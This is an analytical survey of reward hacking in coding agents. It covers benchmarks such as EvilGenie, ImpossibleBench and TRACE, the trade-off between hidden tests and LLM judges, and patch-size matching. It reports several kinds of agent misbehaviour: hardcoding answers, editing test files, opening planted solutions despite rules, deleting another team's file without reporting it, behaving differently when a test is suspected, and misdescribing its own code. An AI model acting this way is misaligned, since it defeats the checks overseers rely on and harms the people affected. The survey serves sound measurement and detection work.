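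The two models differ in all of their later training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. Comparisons within other companies point the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a hacking rate of 0.9%, while its models with heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. However, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Thaman classes as models trained with reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process, had a rate of 0% on the standard jobs. So reinforcement learning does not have to produce a high rate of hacking, at least on easier work. All these models are old by late 2026.

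The benchmark is better evidence about cheating in general than about hardcoding. More than half of the exploits involved skipping required steps or reading answers from files not mentioned in the task, and hardcoding for visible checks was one of several smaller categories. Many of the shortcuts were also easy to prevent. When Thaman restricted file access and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of correct results.

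### Weak tests that did little damage

Rajan had called for an experiment that trains the same model on weak and repaired tests, and Zhang carried out a version of it. MBPP, the collection of Python exercises, has about 3 tests per exercise, and the extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. Zhang trained two copies of a model, basing one copy's reward on the original tests and the other's on only the added tests. Both copies trained on the same 250 exercises for 400 GRPO steps, and Zhang repeated each run five times. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before the results existed.

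The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but training on them barely affected Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's performance on other exercises. When both copies of the model attempted 292 of these, scored on the added tests, the copy trained on the stronger tests was only 0.20 points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). That ruled out a loss of 1.5 points from training on the original tests, the limit Zhang had set in advance. Models from two other families also stayed within the limit. There was good reason to expect a larger difference, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, whereas random grading errors tend to cancel out over many attempts.

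Zhang also found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded attempts that failed the stronger tests did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang searched for signs of deliberate hacks and found none. The mistakes also varied widely. In the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. If the model wasn't using the same trick across many exercises, training could not reinforce it.

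This result counts against a simple version of the length argument. With three tests per exercise, a table of answers would have been short, but the models didn't write one. Training can reinforce a short hack only if the model sometimes produces it.

The result also has limits. Training improved the Qwen model's scores on new exercises by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark. The largest loss consistent with the data, about 0.75 points, would be more than a third of the average gain. On new exercises whose original tests were especially weak, Zhang found that the copy trained on weak tests was 1.6 points behind. That analysis was unplanned, though, and a handful of exercises produced most of the difference, which didn't replicate clearly in the other two families. A larger model or a longer run could give a different result.

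*Investigating reward hacking*, by the open AI research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce reward hacking. The group trained Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and the problem descriptions hinted at the loopholes. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the measured hacking rate rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

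EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not easily extend hacking from one problem to another. It fine-tuned two Qwen 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole, then tested them on 13 new kinds. When not asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new loopholes and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%. But the LeetCode experiment also used a Qwen 3 model, which learned its loophole within 100 steps. The number of loopholes probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments, because one trick worked on every LeetCode problem, whereas a model that learned one of EleutherAI's 26 loopholes still had to find the others.

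### When hardcoding pays

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, so training reinforces a hack only when its reward is above that mean. Hardcoding meets this condition only while the model has the answers to most of the tests that determine the reward and its honest attempts pass too rarely to raise the mean much.

Whether training reinforces hardcoding also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 20 tests determine the reward and the problem statement gives the answers to 3 of them. If a program must pass every test to earn any reward, a table of those 3 answers earns 0. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the table earns 0.15. Even this small reward can produce a large advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If the other seven attempts in a group of eight earn nothing, the table gets an advantage of √7 ≈ +2.6,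 the same as a full solution would have received in its place. If two of the other attempts solve the problem completely, the table's advantage falls to about −0.28. Partial credit can therefore reinforce hardcoding on hard problems and discourage it on easier ones.

X-Coder used partial credit and groups of eight attempts. After training, Wu and colleagues examined four attempts at each of 175 new contest problems and found the 60 hacks mentioned earlier. In 56, the model stored sample answers, and in the other 4 it returned a constant or a similarly crude guess. Since 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test, hardcoding scored essentially nothing on the benchmark.

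That doesn't show whether hardcoding was rewarded during training. Wu and colleagues say that the model occasionally exploited edge cases for partial reward late in reinforcement learning, as the calculation would predict if the training tests included some of the samples. The model may also fall back on hardcoded answers when it can't finish. In one failed attempt, it was running out of room for its reasoning, stopped working on the problem, and wrote that it would produce a solution for the sample input.

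Penalties for cheating follow the same logic. Jiang and colleagues subtracted up to a fixed amount from the reward of any attempt their detector flagged. With a maximum penalty of 0.5, a detected hack still earned at least 0.5, more than an average honest attempt, and 81% of passes were cheats. The share fell to 30% with a maximum of 1 and to 3% with a maximum of 10. Khalifa and colleagues found that much smaller penalties worked in Countdown-Code, where hacking fell below 20% even when a hack earned 0.75. This is probably because their model could learn to solve about 78% of the problems honestly, so a reward of 0.75 was no longer above average.

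Even after strong penalties stopped the hardcoding in Jiang and colleagues' runs, roughly two in five of the passes that the judge considered honest failed the hidden tests.

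## EvilGenie: hidden tests compared with other ways of spotting a hack

An LLM judge and hidden tests can give different results for the same program, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. In late 2025, Gabor and colleagues used human review to find out which was more reliable. On their benchmark, EvilGenie, they compared hidden tests, LLM judges and a check for edited test files. The best judge caught more hacks than the hidden tests, but the programs were short and fairly easy to judge.

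### Contest problems with the tests in reach

EvilGenie uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. For each problem, an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) has ten minutes to work in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the solution, the visible tests with their expected answers, and a script that runs those tests. The agent can change or delete any of these files, including the tests. It can also copy the answers into its program or write a program that looks them up in the test file. Even an agent that never opens the test file can learn some answers, because the script prints the expected output when a test fails.

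Besides the hidden tests, EvilGenie uses an LLM judge and a detector that flags any change to the test files. The judge reads the problem statement and the final program, and classifies the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. It doesn't see the tests or a record of the agent's work, so it can't detect an edited test file.

Gabor and colleagues reviewed by hand every solution from the three main agents that any of five judges or either of the other detectors flagged as a possible hack. They also reviewed solutions that passed every test but that GPT-5, one of the judges, classified as heuristic. They counted stored answers and edits to the tests as hacks, and kept heuristic solutions in a separate category.

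### How often the agents hacked

The three agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are old by late 2026.

Hacks were rare on 145 of the problems. Codex hardcoded answers once and Claude Code three times, while Gemini CLI edited the test script once. Claude Code also wrote 30 heuristic solutions, about one for every five problems.

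Gabor and colleagues call the other nine problems ambiguous because their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. When the input is 1, the pair (A, 1) is valid for every positive A, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). A genuine solution has almost no chance of producing that number. Codex hacked four of the nine problems, Claude Code three and Gemini CLI two, which together make up 9 of the 14 hacks.

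The reported rate also depends heavily on what counts as a hack. GPT-5, as the judge, flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs under the strict definition and 25.3% when heuristics were included.

Gabor and colleagues also tested seven models with the same set of tools and found no clear overall trend in hacking over time. Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less than its older ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not hack at all. However, the models improved while the problems stayed the same, so newer models may still hack on harder tasks. Thaman tested 13 models and found that all of them cheated more on harder versions of the same tasks, which makes this plausible.

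### What the hidden tests caught and missed

The paper reports its results for each agent as percentages. Converted to counts and added together, they cover 462 solutions:

| Label after review | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests, failed hidden ones | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 263 | 4 | 143 |
| Reward hack | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Heuristic or other misbehaviour | 8 | 3 | 27 |

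Most of the solutions labeled legitimate had no human review, because no detector had flagged them. Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked that group.

Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, seven were hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts used a correct method that was too slow for the largest test, which was hidden, and the fourth missed an edge case. These results support Khalifa and colleagues' rule that a visible pass followed by a hidden failure does not by itself prove hacking.

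Each of the four honest programs failed only one hidden test, so an evaluator could wait for several failures before suspecting a hack. This would work well against programs that contain only stored answers. It would work less well against programs that combine stored answers with a general algorithm, because they can pass many of the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues say agents frequently wrote programs of this kind.

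Hidden tests can also miss a hack or a heuristic. Four hacks passed every test. In one of them, Gemini CLI edited the test script to remove the time limit after a failed run. Its final program was correct and would have passed without the edit.

Three of Claude Code's heuristics also passed every test without solving the problem in general, because the LiveCodeBench tests covered the possible inputs poorly. One program with this kind of shortcut printed 0 for all but the smallest inputs, and its code included a comment with the guess that most large tests had that answer. If the guess is right, randomly chosen hidden tests will rarely expose the program, since they have the same weakness as the visible ones.

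### Why the judge did better

As a judge, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other solutions. The hidden tests missed half of the hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the legitimate attempts (4 of 410). Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added very little to a good judge.

By reading the code, a judge gets information that a test score leaves out. The judge can easily recognize a list of stored answers even when the rest of the program works, and can tell that a slow but correct algorithm is an honest attempt. But the judge can also accept an incorrect program as an honest attempt.

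Both hacks that the GPT-5 judge missed involved a problem with a faulty test. The problem asked for positive integers, but the test expected 3 and 0. The agent added special code to produce this invalid answer, and the judge, which could not see the test, may have taken the code for a mistake. Two of the judge's three false alarms were programs that calculated the right number and then adjusted the decimal places to match particular tests.

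The comparison included only 14 hacks. Any hack that escaped every detector would probably have escaped human review too, so the true miss rates could be higher. Hidden tests written to expose shortcuts might also have caught more hacks than EvilGenie's random sample of tests did. Hidden tests usually cost less to run than a judge and, unlike a judge, can't be influenced by text planted in a program.

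### Judges on longer and subtler work

A contest solution is usually one short file with a precise specification. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found hacks in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on more complex tasks. A judge missed 16.7% of hacks on those tasks, the same share as on EvilGenie, but its false alarm rate was 4.6%. At these rates, a judge checking 1,000 runs would catch about 19 of 23 hacks and wrongly flag about 45 honest runs, so most of its flags would be false.

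*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a harder test for judges. It contains 517 records of coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, which average 26 messages, and three software engineers checked them. In one hacked session, the assistant copies the true labels into a model's predictions to raise the model's test score. In another, it changes a time limit instead of making the code faster.

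The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it compared several sessions and 45% when it read one at a time. The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but it defines the detection rate as a macro F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For hacks, precision is the share of flagged sessions that contain one, and recall is the share of hacks that the judge flags. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hacks and harmless sessions. Random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split set, so 63% is only moderately better. A judge that called every session harmless would catch no hacks but still score about 33% on the full TRACE set.

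The comparison setting gives the judge up to ten sessions at once, to imitate a GRPO group. Judges did better when more sessions were harmless, presumably because they could see what normal work looked like. They had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of a task than with those visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both.

The judges in TRACE faced a different problem from those in EvilGenie, so the two results don't contradict each other. The instructions for generating TRACE called for hacks that emerge gradually and for harmless sessions that take effort to recognize as such. Its 54 kinds of hack also include padding code with comments, which has little to do with hardcoded tests. Judges may have improved since GPT-5.2. Still, a judge's accuracy on short contest programs is a poor guide to its accuracy on long coding sessions.

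Asking the model whether it cheated is easier but unreliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating. The models described it as wrong less than half of the time, and some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

### Tests that contradict the task

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by designing tasks where cheating leaves clear evidence. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they are wrong or contradict each other. An honest solution must fail at least one, so a solution that passes them all counts as a hack.

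In the payroll example, the evaluator could change one of the three visible tests to expect a count that includes a public holiday. The honest 60-line patch would then pass two tests and fail the third. A patch that passed all three would need a special case for that pair of dates. The label would be the same whether the special case took one line or fifty, so this method avoids the problem of patch size.

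Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 hacked about 0% of the impossible LiveCodeBench problems and 44% of the ambiguous problems in EvilGenie. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were about 5% and 33%. They suggest that models may be more likely to hardcode an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. The EvilGenie figures are rough because they come from only nine ambiguous problems.

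Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four newer models on both benchmarks: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. All four hacked between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of the EvilGenie samples. Different researchers ran the older models, so changes in the set-up may explain part of the increase on ImpossibleBench.

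A pass on ImpossibleBench shows that the model followed the tests when they conflicted with the specification, but not how often it would cheat on a task it could solve honestly. In many of the recorded hacks, the model corrected the faulty test. This broke an explicit instruction not to modify the tests, but Gabor and colleagues point out that a user would arguably want it. The benchmark can also miss hacks, because it doesn't count an agent that tries to cheat but still fails a test.

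### Planted shortcuts

Another design leaves the task solvable and adds a shortcut that the evaluator can monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes the general method. The designer lists the possible hacks in advance and writes a rule for each that returns 1 if an action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise, so detecting a hack requires no judge.

Roth and colleagues applied this method to the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, which tests how well agents work at a command line. They added a folder named "admin" containing the reference solution and the tests, along with software that recorded any access to those files. Each of five models attempted every task under five versions of the instructions, for 2,225 runs.

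Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of its runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about an information leak reduced it to 5.7%. When the instructions prohibited opening solution or test files, the rate fell to zero. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% without a warning to 59.8% with the general one, and it still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when the instructions named the folder and prohibited reading it.

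These measurements are good evidence that an agent accessed the files, but weaker evidence that it meant to cheat. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without it. That is hard to equate with what happened under the strictest instruction, when GLM-5.2 ran the planted scripts and then reasoned that the rule prohibited reading them but perhaps not running them.

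The monitoring also misses cheating that does not involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking. The bound depends on counting every access to those files as a hack, including accidental ones.

A model's rank by hacking rate also depends on the benchmark. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on all three benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. A model's tendency to open leaked solutions therefore seems partly separate from its tendency to satisfy faulty tests.

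### Rates in late 2026

The most recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates are 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Older or smaller models can be much worse. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

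These are not rates of hardcoding, since cheating here includes crossing a boundary as well as tampering with a score, according to Faisal. The scenarios span 11 environments. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Hidden tests of the agent's code would not detect this behavior.

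### When a model knows it is being tested

All of these rates come from tests, and some models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In November 2026, peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the added sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

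This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added sentence told the model that someone was measuring its behaviour, so it may also have acted as a warning against shortcuts, like the general warning that halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. But Fable 5.1 barely changed with the same sentence, so the newer model at least seems to respond more strongly to this kind of cue.

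A measured hack rate therefore combines two rates. If q is the share of runs in which the model believes it is being tested, then

measured rate = q × (rate when it believes this) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

If the rate is 7% when the model recognizes a test and 34% when it doesn't, a benchmark that it recognizes half the time would show 20.5%, and one that it always recognizes would show 7%. In ordinary work, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 34%. The real rate could be even higher, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added sentence.

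Awareness can also distort comparisons between models. Fable 5.1 cheated about 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the sentence, and about 7.6 times as often with it. A benchmark that looks artificial could therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement from one version to the next.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts, the signs were strong enough to link that belief to a specific choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. However, cheema argues that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

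Low rates also need checking for grading errors. Across peralice's full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some runs the automatic grader flagged looked like false alarms at first, because the model's account of its solution sounded honest. But the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had reported, and the difference mattered. Anyone who relied on the model's explanation would have recorded an even lower rate.

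## WitnessGym and studies of agent patches: comparing changes of equal size

Suspected hacks may do worse on hidden tests than ordinary patches partly because the two groups differ in patch size. A size-matched baseline removes that difference. To build one, an evaluator decides which lines to count, chooses the comparison patches, matches them by size, and checks the match before comparing results.

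### Which lines to count

Coding agents often add tests and documentation along with a fix, so the size of a patch depends heavily on which lines are counted. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured 6,728 successful patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's developers. Leaving out test files lowered the ratio to 1.09, and counting only code lowered it to 0.86. Much of the 2.33 ratio comes from counting the models' tests but not the developers' tests, which SWE-bench stores separately from the gold patch.

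Goel and colleagues sorted edits with simple rules. They identified tests, documentation and configuration by file name or folder. In Python files, they didn't count an edit as code if it changed only comments, formatting or function docstrings. *PAFT* (2026) similarly removes comments and standardizes spacing before counting added and deleted lines. It also counts changed tokens, which helps because a programmer can write the same statement on one line or five.

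An evaluator looking for reward hacking should count test edits separately and not discard them, since editing the tests is one way to cheat.

### Choosing and matching the comparison patches

The evaluator can match on the size of the gold patch or the size of the suspect patch. The gold patch's size is a property of the task and doesn't depend on what the model did. The suspect patch's size may be a result of hacking, since hacks are often short. If the evaluator pairs a 3-line hack with a 3-line honest fix from another task, they are probably comparing an attempt at a hard problem with an attempt at an easy one.

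Honest patches of similar size for the same task make the best comparison, but they may not exist. In the payroll example, the honest fix took 60 lines, and it may be impossible to write one in 3. If so, the evaluator should report the hack as unmatched. Pairing it with the shortest honest fix available, which might have 40 lines, would still leave a large size difference between the two patches.

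When comparison patches exist, the evaluator can pair each suspect patch with one of similar size, say within 25%, or sort both groups into size bands and compare them within each band. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) used five bands based on the ratio of an agent's patch to the gold patch: below 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8, 0.8 to 1.25, 1.25 to 2, and above 2. Ratios suit patch sizes better than fixed differences because five extra lines double a 5-line patch but add only 1% to a 500-line one. Narrower bands match sizes more closely but hold fewer patches.

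The last step before comparing results is to check the individual patch sizes in the two matched groups, because groups with the same average can contain very different sizes. For example, two patches of 30 lines have the same average as one of 1 line and one of 59. Groups that are well matched on size can also still differ in other ways, such as the project or the number of files changed.

### Paired bugs in WitnessGym

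WitnessGym tests whether coding agents can write a test that exposes a reported bug. Its 1,300 cases are bugs that a coding agent planted in six Java projects. To check whether the planted bugs looked realistic, Qi and colleagues asked two models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to tell them apart from historical bugs. If the two groups had not been matched for patch size, a model might have succeeded just by noticing that one group had longer patches.

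Qi and colleagues sampled 700 planted bugs and matched them to 700 historical ones by project and edit size, also taking into account the type of bug and the number of files and separate edits. They reversed the historical fixes so that every patch turned working code into buggy code, and gave all the patches the same formatting. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and chose the patch that looked more realistic.

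GPT-5.6-Terra chose the historical bug 51.64% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 52.14% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Qi and colleagues called the two groups equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval lay entirely between 45% and 55%. The intervals were 49.1% to 54.2% and 49.6% to 54.6%, so both judges met this requirement. This is stronger evidence than a test that finds no significant difference, like the one Smith and colleagues used for trimmed patches, because a small or noisy study would have failed the equivalence requirement.

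A judge can also score 50% because it is bad at the task. To check this, Qi and colleagues took 100 of the pairs and added needless helper functions, redundant wrappers or unnatural comments to the planted bugs. Accuracy rose to 92.0% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 84.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the judges can recognize obvious signs of artificial code. But the additions presumably made those patches longer than their partners, so size may have helped the judges.

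The judges were only slightly better than chance at spotting the planted bugs. When they saw one patch at a time, they were right 51.7% and 52.1% of the time, and both confidence intervals lay just above 50%. In about a third of the pairs, they chose a different patch when the order changed.

Qi and colleagues give no tolerance for the size match and no table of sizes in the two groups, which leaves some doubt about how well the sizes matched. Some of the planted bugs were long, because the agent restructured the code around a bug up to ten times after planting it. In 400 cases with one type of bug, the average patch grew from 65 lines after one round of restructuring to 244 after ten. Historical bugs of that length may have been hard to find, since real fixes are often short. Qi and colleagues also did not show the judges unmatched pairs, so the study did not measure how useful a clue size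 would have been.

The same design would work for reward hacking, which WitnessGym does not study. An evaluator could pair known hacks with honest patches of the same size from the same projects and ask a judge to pick out the hacks. A judge that did well on unmatched pairs but fell to 50% on matched ones would probably have been relying on size.

### A worked example with two size bands

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has 100 patches from a model suspected of hacking and 100 from other models. All 200 pass the visible tests, and the table shows how many also pass the hidden tests.

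| Patch size | Suspect patches that pass | Other patches that pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 points |
| Large | 14 of 20 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 20 points |
| All | 46 of 100 (46%) | 84 of 100 (84%) | 38 points |

The raw difference is 38 points, but the difference within each size band is only 20. If the other models had written the same mix of sizes as the suspect model, with 80% small patches and 20% large ones, their pass rate would have been 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66% instead of 84%. Patch size therefore accounts for 18 of the 38 points, and the remaining 20 are the difference between 66% and the suspect model's 46%.

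Pairing gives the same answer but uses fewer patches. There are only 20 small patches from the other models and 20 large ones from the suspect model, so the evaluator can form at most 40 pairs without reusing a patch, which leaves 120 patches unused. On average, 22 of the 40 suspect patches and 30 of their partners would pass, or 55% against 75%.

Matching also makes the estimate less certain. The 95% confidence interval is about 26 to 50 points for the raw difference and about 0 to 40 points for the difference adjusted to the suspect model's mix of sizes. The adjusted interval is wider mainly because the adjustment depends heavily on the 20 small patches from the other models. Evaluators who plan to match by size therefore need plenty of comparison patches in the sizes where suspect patches are common.

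In this example large patches pass more often, which makes the suspect model look worse than it is. In practice, it may be more common for small patches to pass more often, since harder tasks tend to need longer fixes. Suppose we swap the pass rates for small and large patches, so that the suspect model passes with 70% of its small patches and 40% of its large ones, and the other models with 90% and 60%. The overall pass rates become 64% for the suspect model and 66% for the others. A raw comparison would then show almost no difference, although the suspect model is still 20 points worse at every size.

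If the difference varies between bands, the evaluator also has to choose how to weight the bands in an average. For example, if the difference is 30 points for small patches and 10 for large ones, the average is 26 points when weighted by the suspect model's mix of sizes and 14 when weighted by the other models' mix. Reporting each band separately avoids hiding the effect of this choice.

### Why robustness per changed line fails

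Correcting for patch size by dividing the hidden pass rate by the number of lines ranks the two payroll patches in the wrong order. The 3-line hack has a hidden pass rate of 0.1 and scores 0.1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.033 per line, while the genuine 60-line fix has a rate of 1 and scores 1 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.017. The hack therefore scores twice as high as the fix.

If two patches have the same size, dividing both pass rates by that size can't change which is higher. If their sizes differ, the division favours the shorter patch, because even a perfect patch of n lines scores only 1/n. Any genuine payroll fix longer than 30 lines would therefore score lower than this hack.

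The measure is also easy to exploit. Since the old code already passes one hidden test, adding one line that does nothing would score 0.1, three times the hack's score. Putting the hack's three checks on one line would also score 0.1.

Pass rates do not rise in proportion to the number of lines in a patch, partly because they cannot exceed 1. A patch twice as long does not normally pass twice as many hidden tests, so dividing the pass rate by the number of lines is a poor way to control for size.

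Subtracting the unpatched program's hidden pass rate before dividing helps in this case. The hack then scores 0 and the honest fix scores 0.9 ÷ 60 = 0.015. But if the hack happened to pass one more hidden test, it would score 0.1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.033, again higher than the honest fix.

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that reports hidden tests passed per changed line, although one may exist. The closest measure is edit precision, which Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, define roughly as

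edit precision = edited lines needed for the repair ÷ all edited lines

Edit precision measures how much of a patch the repair needs, so it avoids the automatic bonus for short patches. A 60-line patch scores 1 if the repair needs all 60 lines. But which lines count as needed depends on the tests, so the measure is only as good as they are. With just the three visible payroll tests, the hack would score 1 and the honest fix would score less, just as trimming with those tests would leave the hack intact but remove lines from the fix.

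### Measures that account for size

An evaluator can usually compare two patches for the same task by their hidden pass rates without correcting for size, and this ranks the payroll patches correctly. Size becomes a problem when the evaluator averages over many tasks or compares groups of patches.

One solution is to subtract the results of similar patches:

size-matched difference = hidden pass rate of the patch − average hidden pass rate of patches of similar size for the same task

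Averaging this difference over a model's patches shows whether they generalize better or worse than others of their size. The comparison patches should come from attempts a reviewer has judged honest. If every other short patch for the payroll bug were also a hack, the 3-line hack would get a difference of 0 and look normal.

With too few patches for close matching, an evaluator can use a regression, which estimates the effect of size from all the patches at once:

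hidden pass rate = a + b × suspect + c × log₁₀(lines)

"Suspect" is 1 for patches from the suspect group and 0 for the rest, and b is the difference between the groups at equal size. The logarithm treats a change from 3 to 6 lines like one from 30 to 60, and it keeps a few very large patches from dominating the result. If all the small patches in the worked example have 5 lines and all the large ones 50, the regression gives a = 39, b = −20 and c = 30 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size adds 30 points, and the suspect group scores 20 points lower at any given size. For patches that either pass or fail, a logistic regression makes the same comparison and keeps the predicted rates between 0% and 100%.

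A regression can mislead because it produces an estimate even when the groups have no sizes in common. If every hack had fewer than 10 lines and every genuine fix more than 50, b would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Sorting the patches into size bands first would reveal the problem, because no band would contain both groups.

Goel and colleagues used the logarithm of size in this way when they studied how much of each successful patch was necessary. Agents' patches had a larger share of unneeded code on tasks with larger developer fixes (p < 0.001), while task difficulty had no significant effect. Part of the size effect comes from their measure, which always counts a successful patch with a single block of code as fully needed.

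### How large agents' patches are

Many studies describe an agent's patch by its ratio to the gold patch. Shayanfar and colleagues used the logarithm of this ratio:

log₁₀(lines in the agent's patch ÷ lines in the gold patch)

A value of 0 means equal size, 0.30 means twice as long and −0.30 means half as long. The logarithm gives equal weight to proportional increases and decreases. If one patch is twice as long as the gold patch and another is half as long, their ratios average 1.25, which suggests a tendency to write too much, but their logarithms average 0.

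Shayanfar and colleagues calculated this for 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved across five benchmarks. The median was near 0 on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Gym Lite and FEA-Bench. The agent's patches tended to be longer than the gold patches on FeatBench and shorter on FeatureBench, although both benchmarks ask for new features.

The way each benchmark was built may explain the difference. FeatBench uses changes in which developers edited existing functions without adding new ones, and it gives the agent no hints about the design. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines from a working program, and the agent must restore the missing feature. Comments and descriptive text make up 33.8% of its gold patches, and an agent can pass the tests without restoring them. Omitted comments can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also changed fewer files and functions. It may have found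 simpler designs, or the tests may have missed incomplete work. A patch shorter than the gold patch is therefore worth inspecting, but its length isn't evidence of a hack.

The usual patch size also depends on the model and the software that runs it. Claude Opus 4.6 changed about as many files as the gold patch in 54% of its successful runs, compared with 17% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Three Qwen models changed more than twice as many files as the gold patch in 60% to 70% of their successful runs. These models solved different sets of tasks, so the figures don't show how they would compare on the same tasks.

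Some agents have written far more code than developers. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), developers' patches for 424 SWE-bench Verified tasks averaged 38.7 lines. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by late 2026, averaged 22.0 lines (Agentless), 101.5 (SWE-agent) and 474.2 (OpenHands), including failed patches. OpenHands averaged 857 lines on the easiest tasks and 210 on moderate ones, so task difficulty can't explain its long patches. On the easiest tasks, it added seven or eight new files per patch, most of which were not tests that reproduced the bug.

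In that study, the agent that wrote longer patches overfit more often. Ceka and colleagues counted a patch as overfitting if it passed a test the agent had written to reproduce the bug but failed the benchmark's tests. SWE-agent's overfitting rate was 17% to 26%, while Agentless, which wrote much shorter patches, had a rate of 4% to 5%. The two agents work very differently, so patch size may have nothing to do with the gap, but a rule that treats short patches as suspicious would have singled out Agentless, the agent with the lower rate.

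### Unneeded code in patches of similar size

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified in *Refine After Generation*. They found that the median system's successful patches contained about 122% more changes than the developers' patches. This is a ratio of about 2.22, close to the 2.33 that Goel and colleagues found before they removed tests and documentation.

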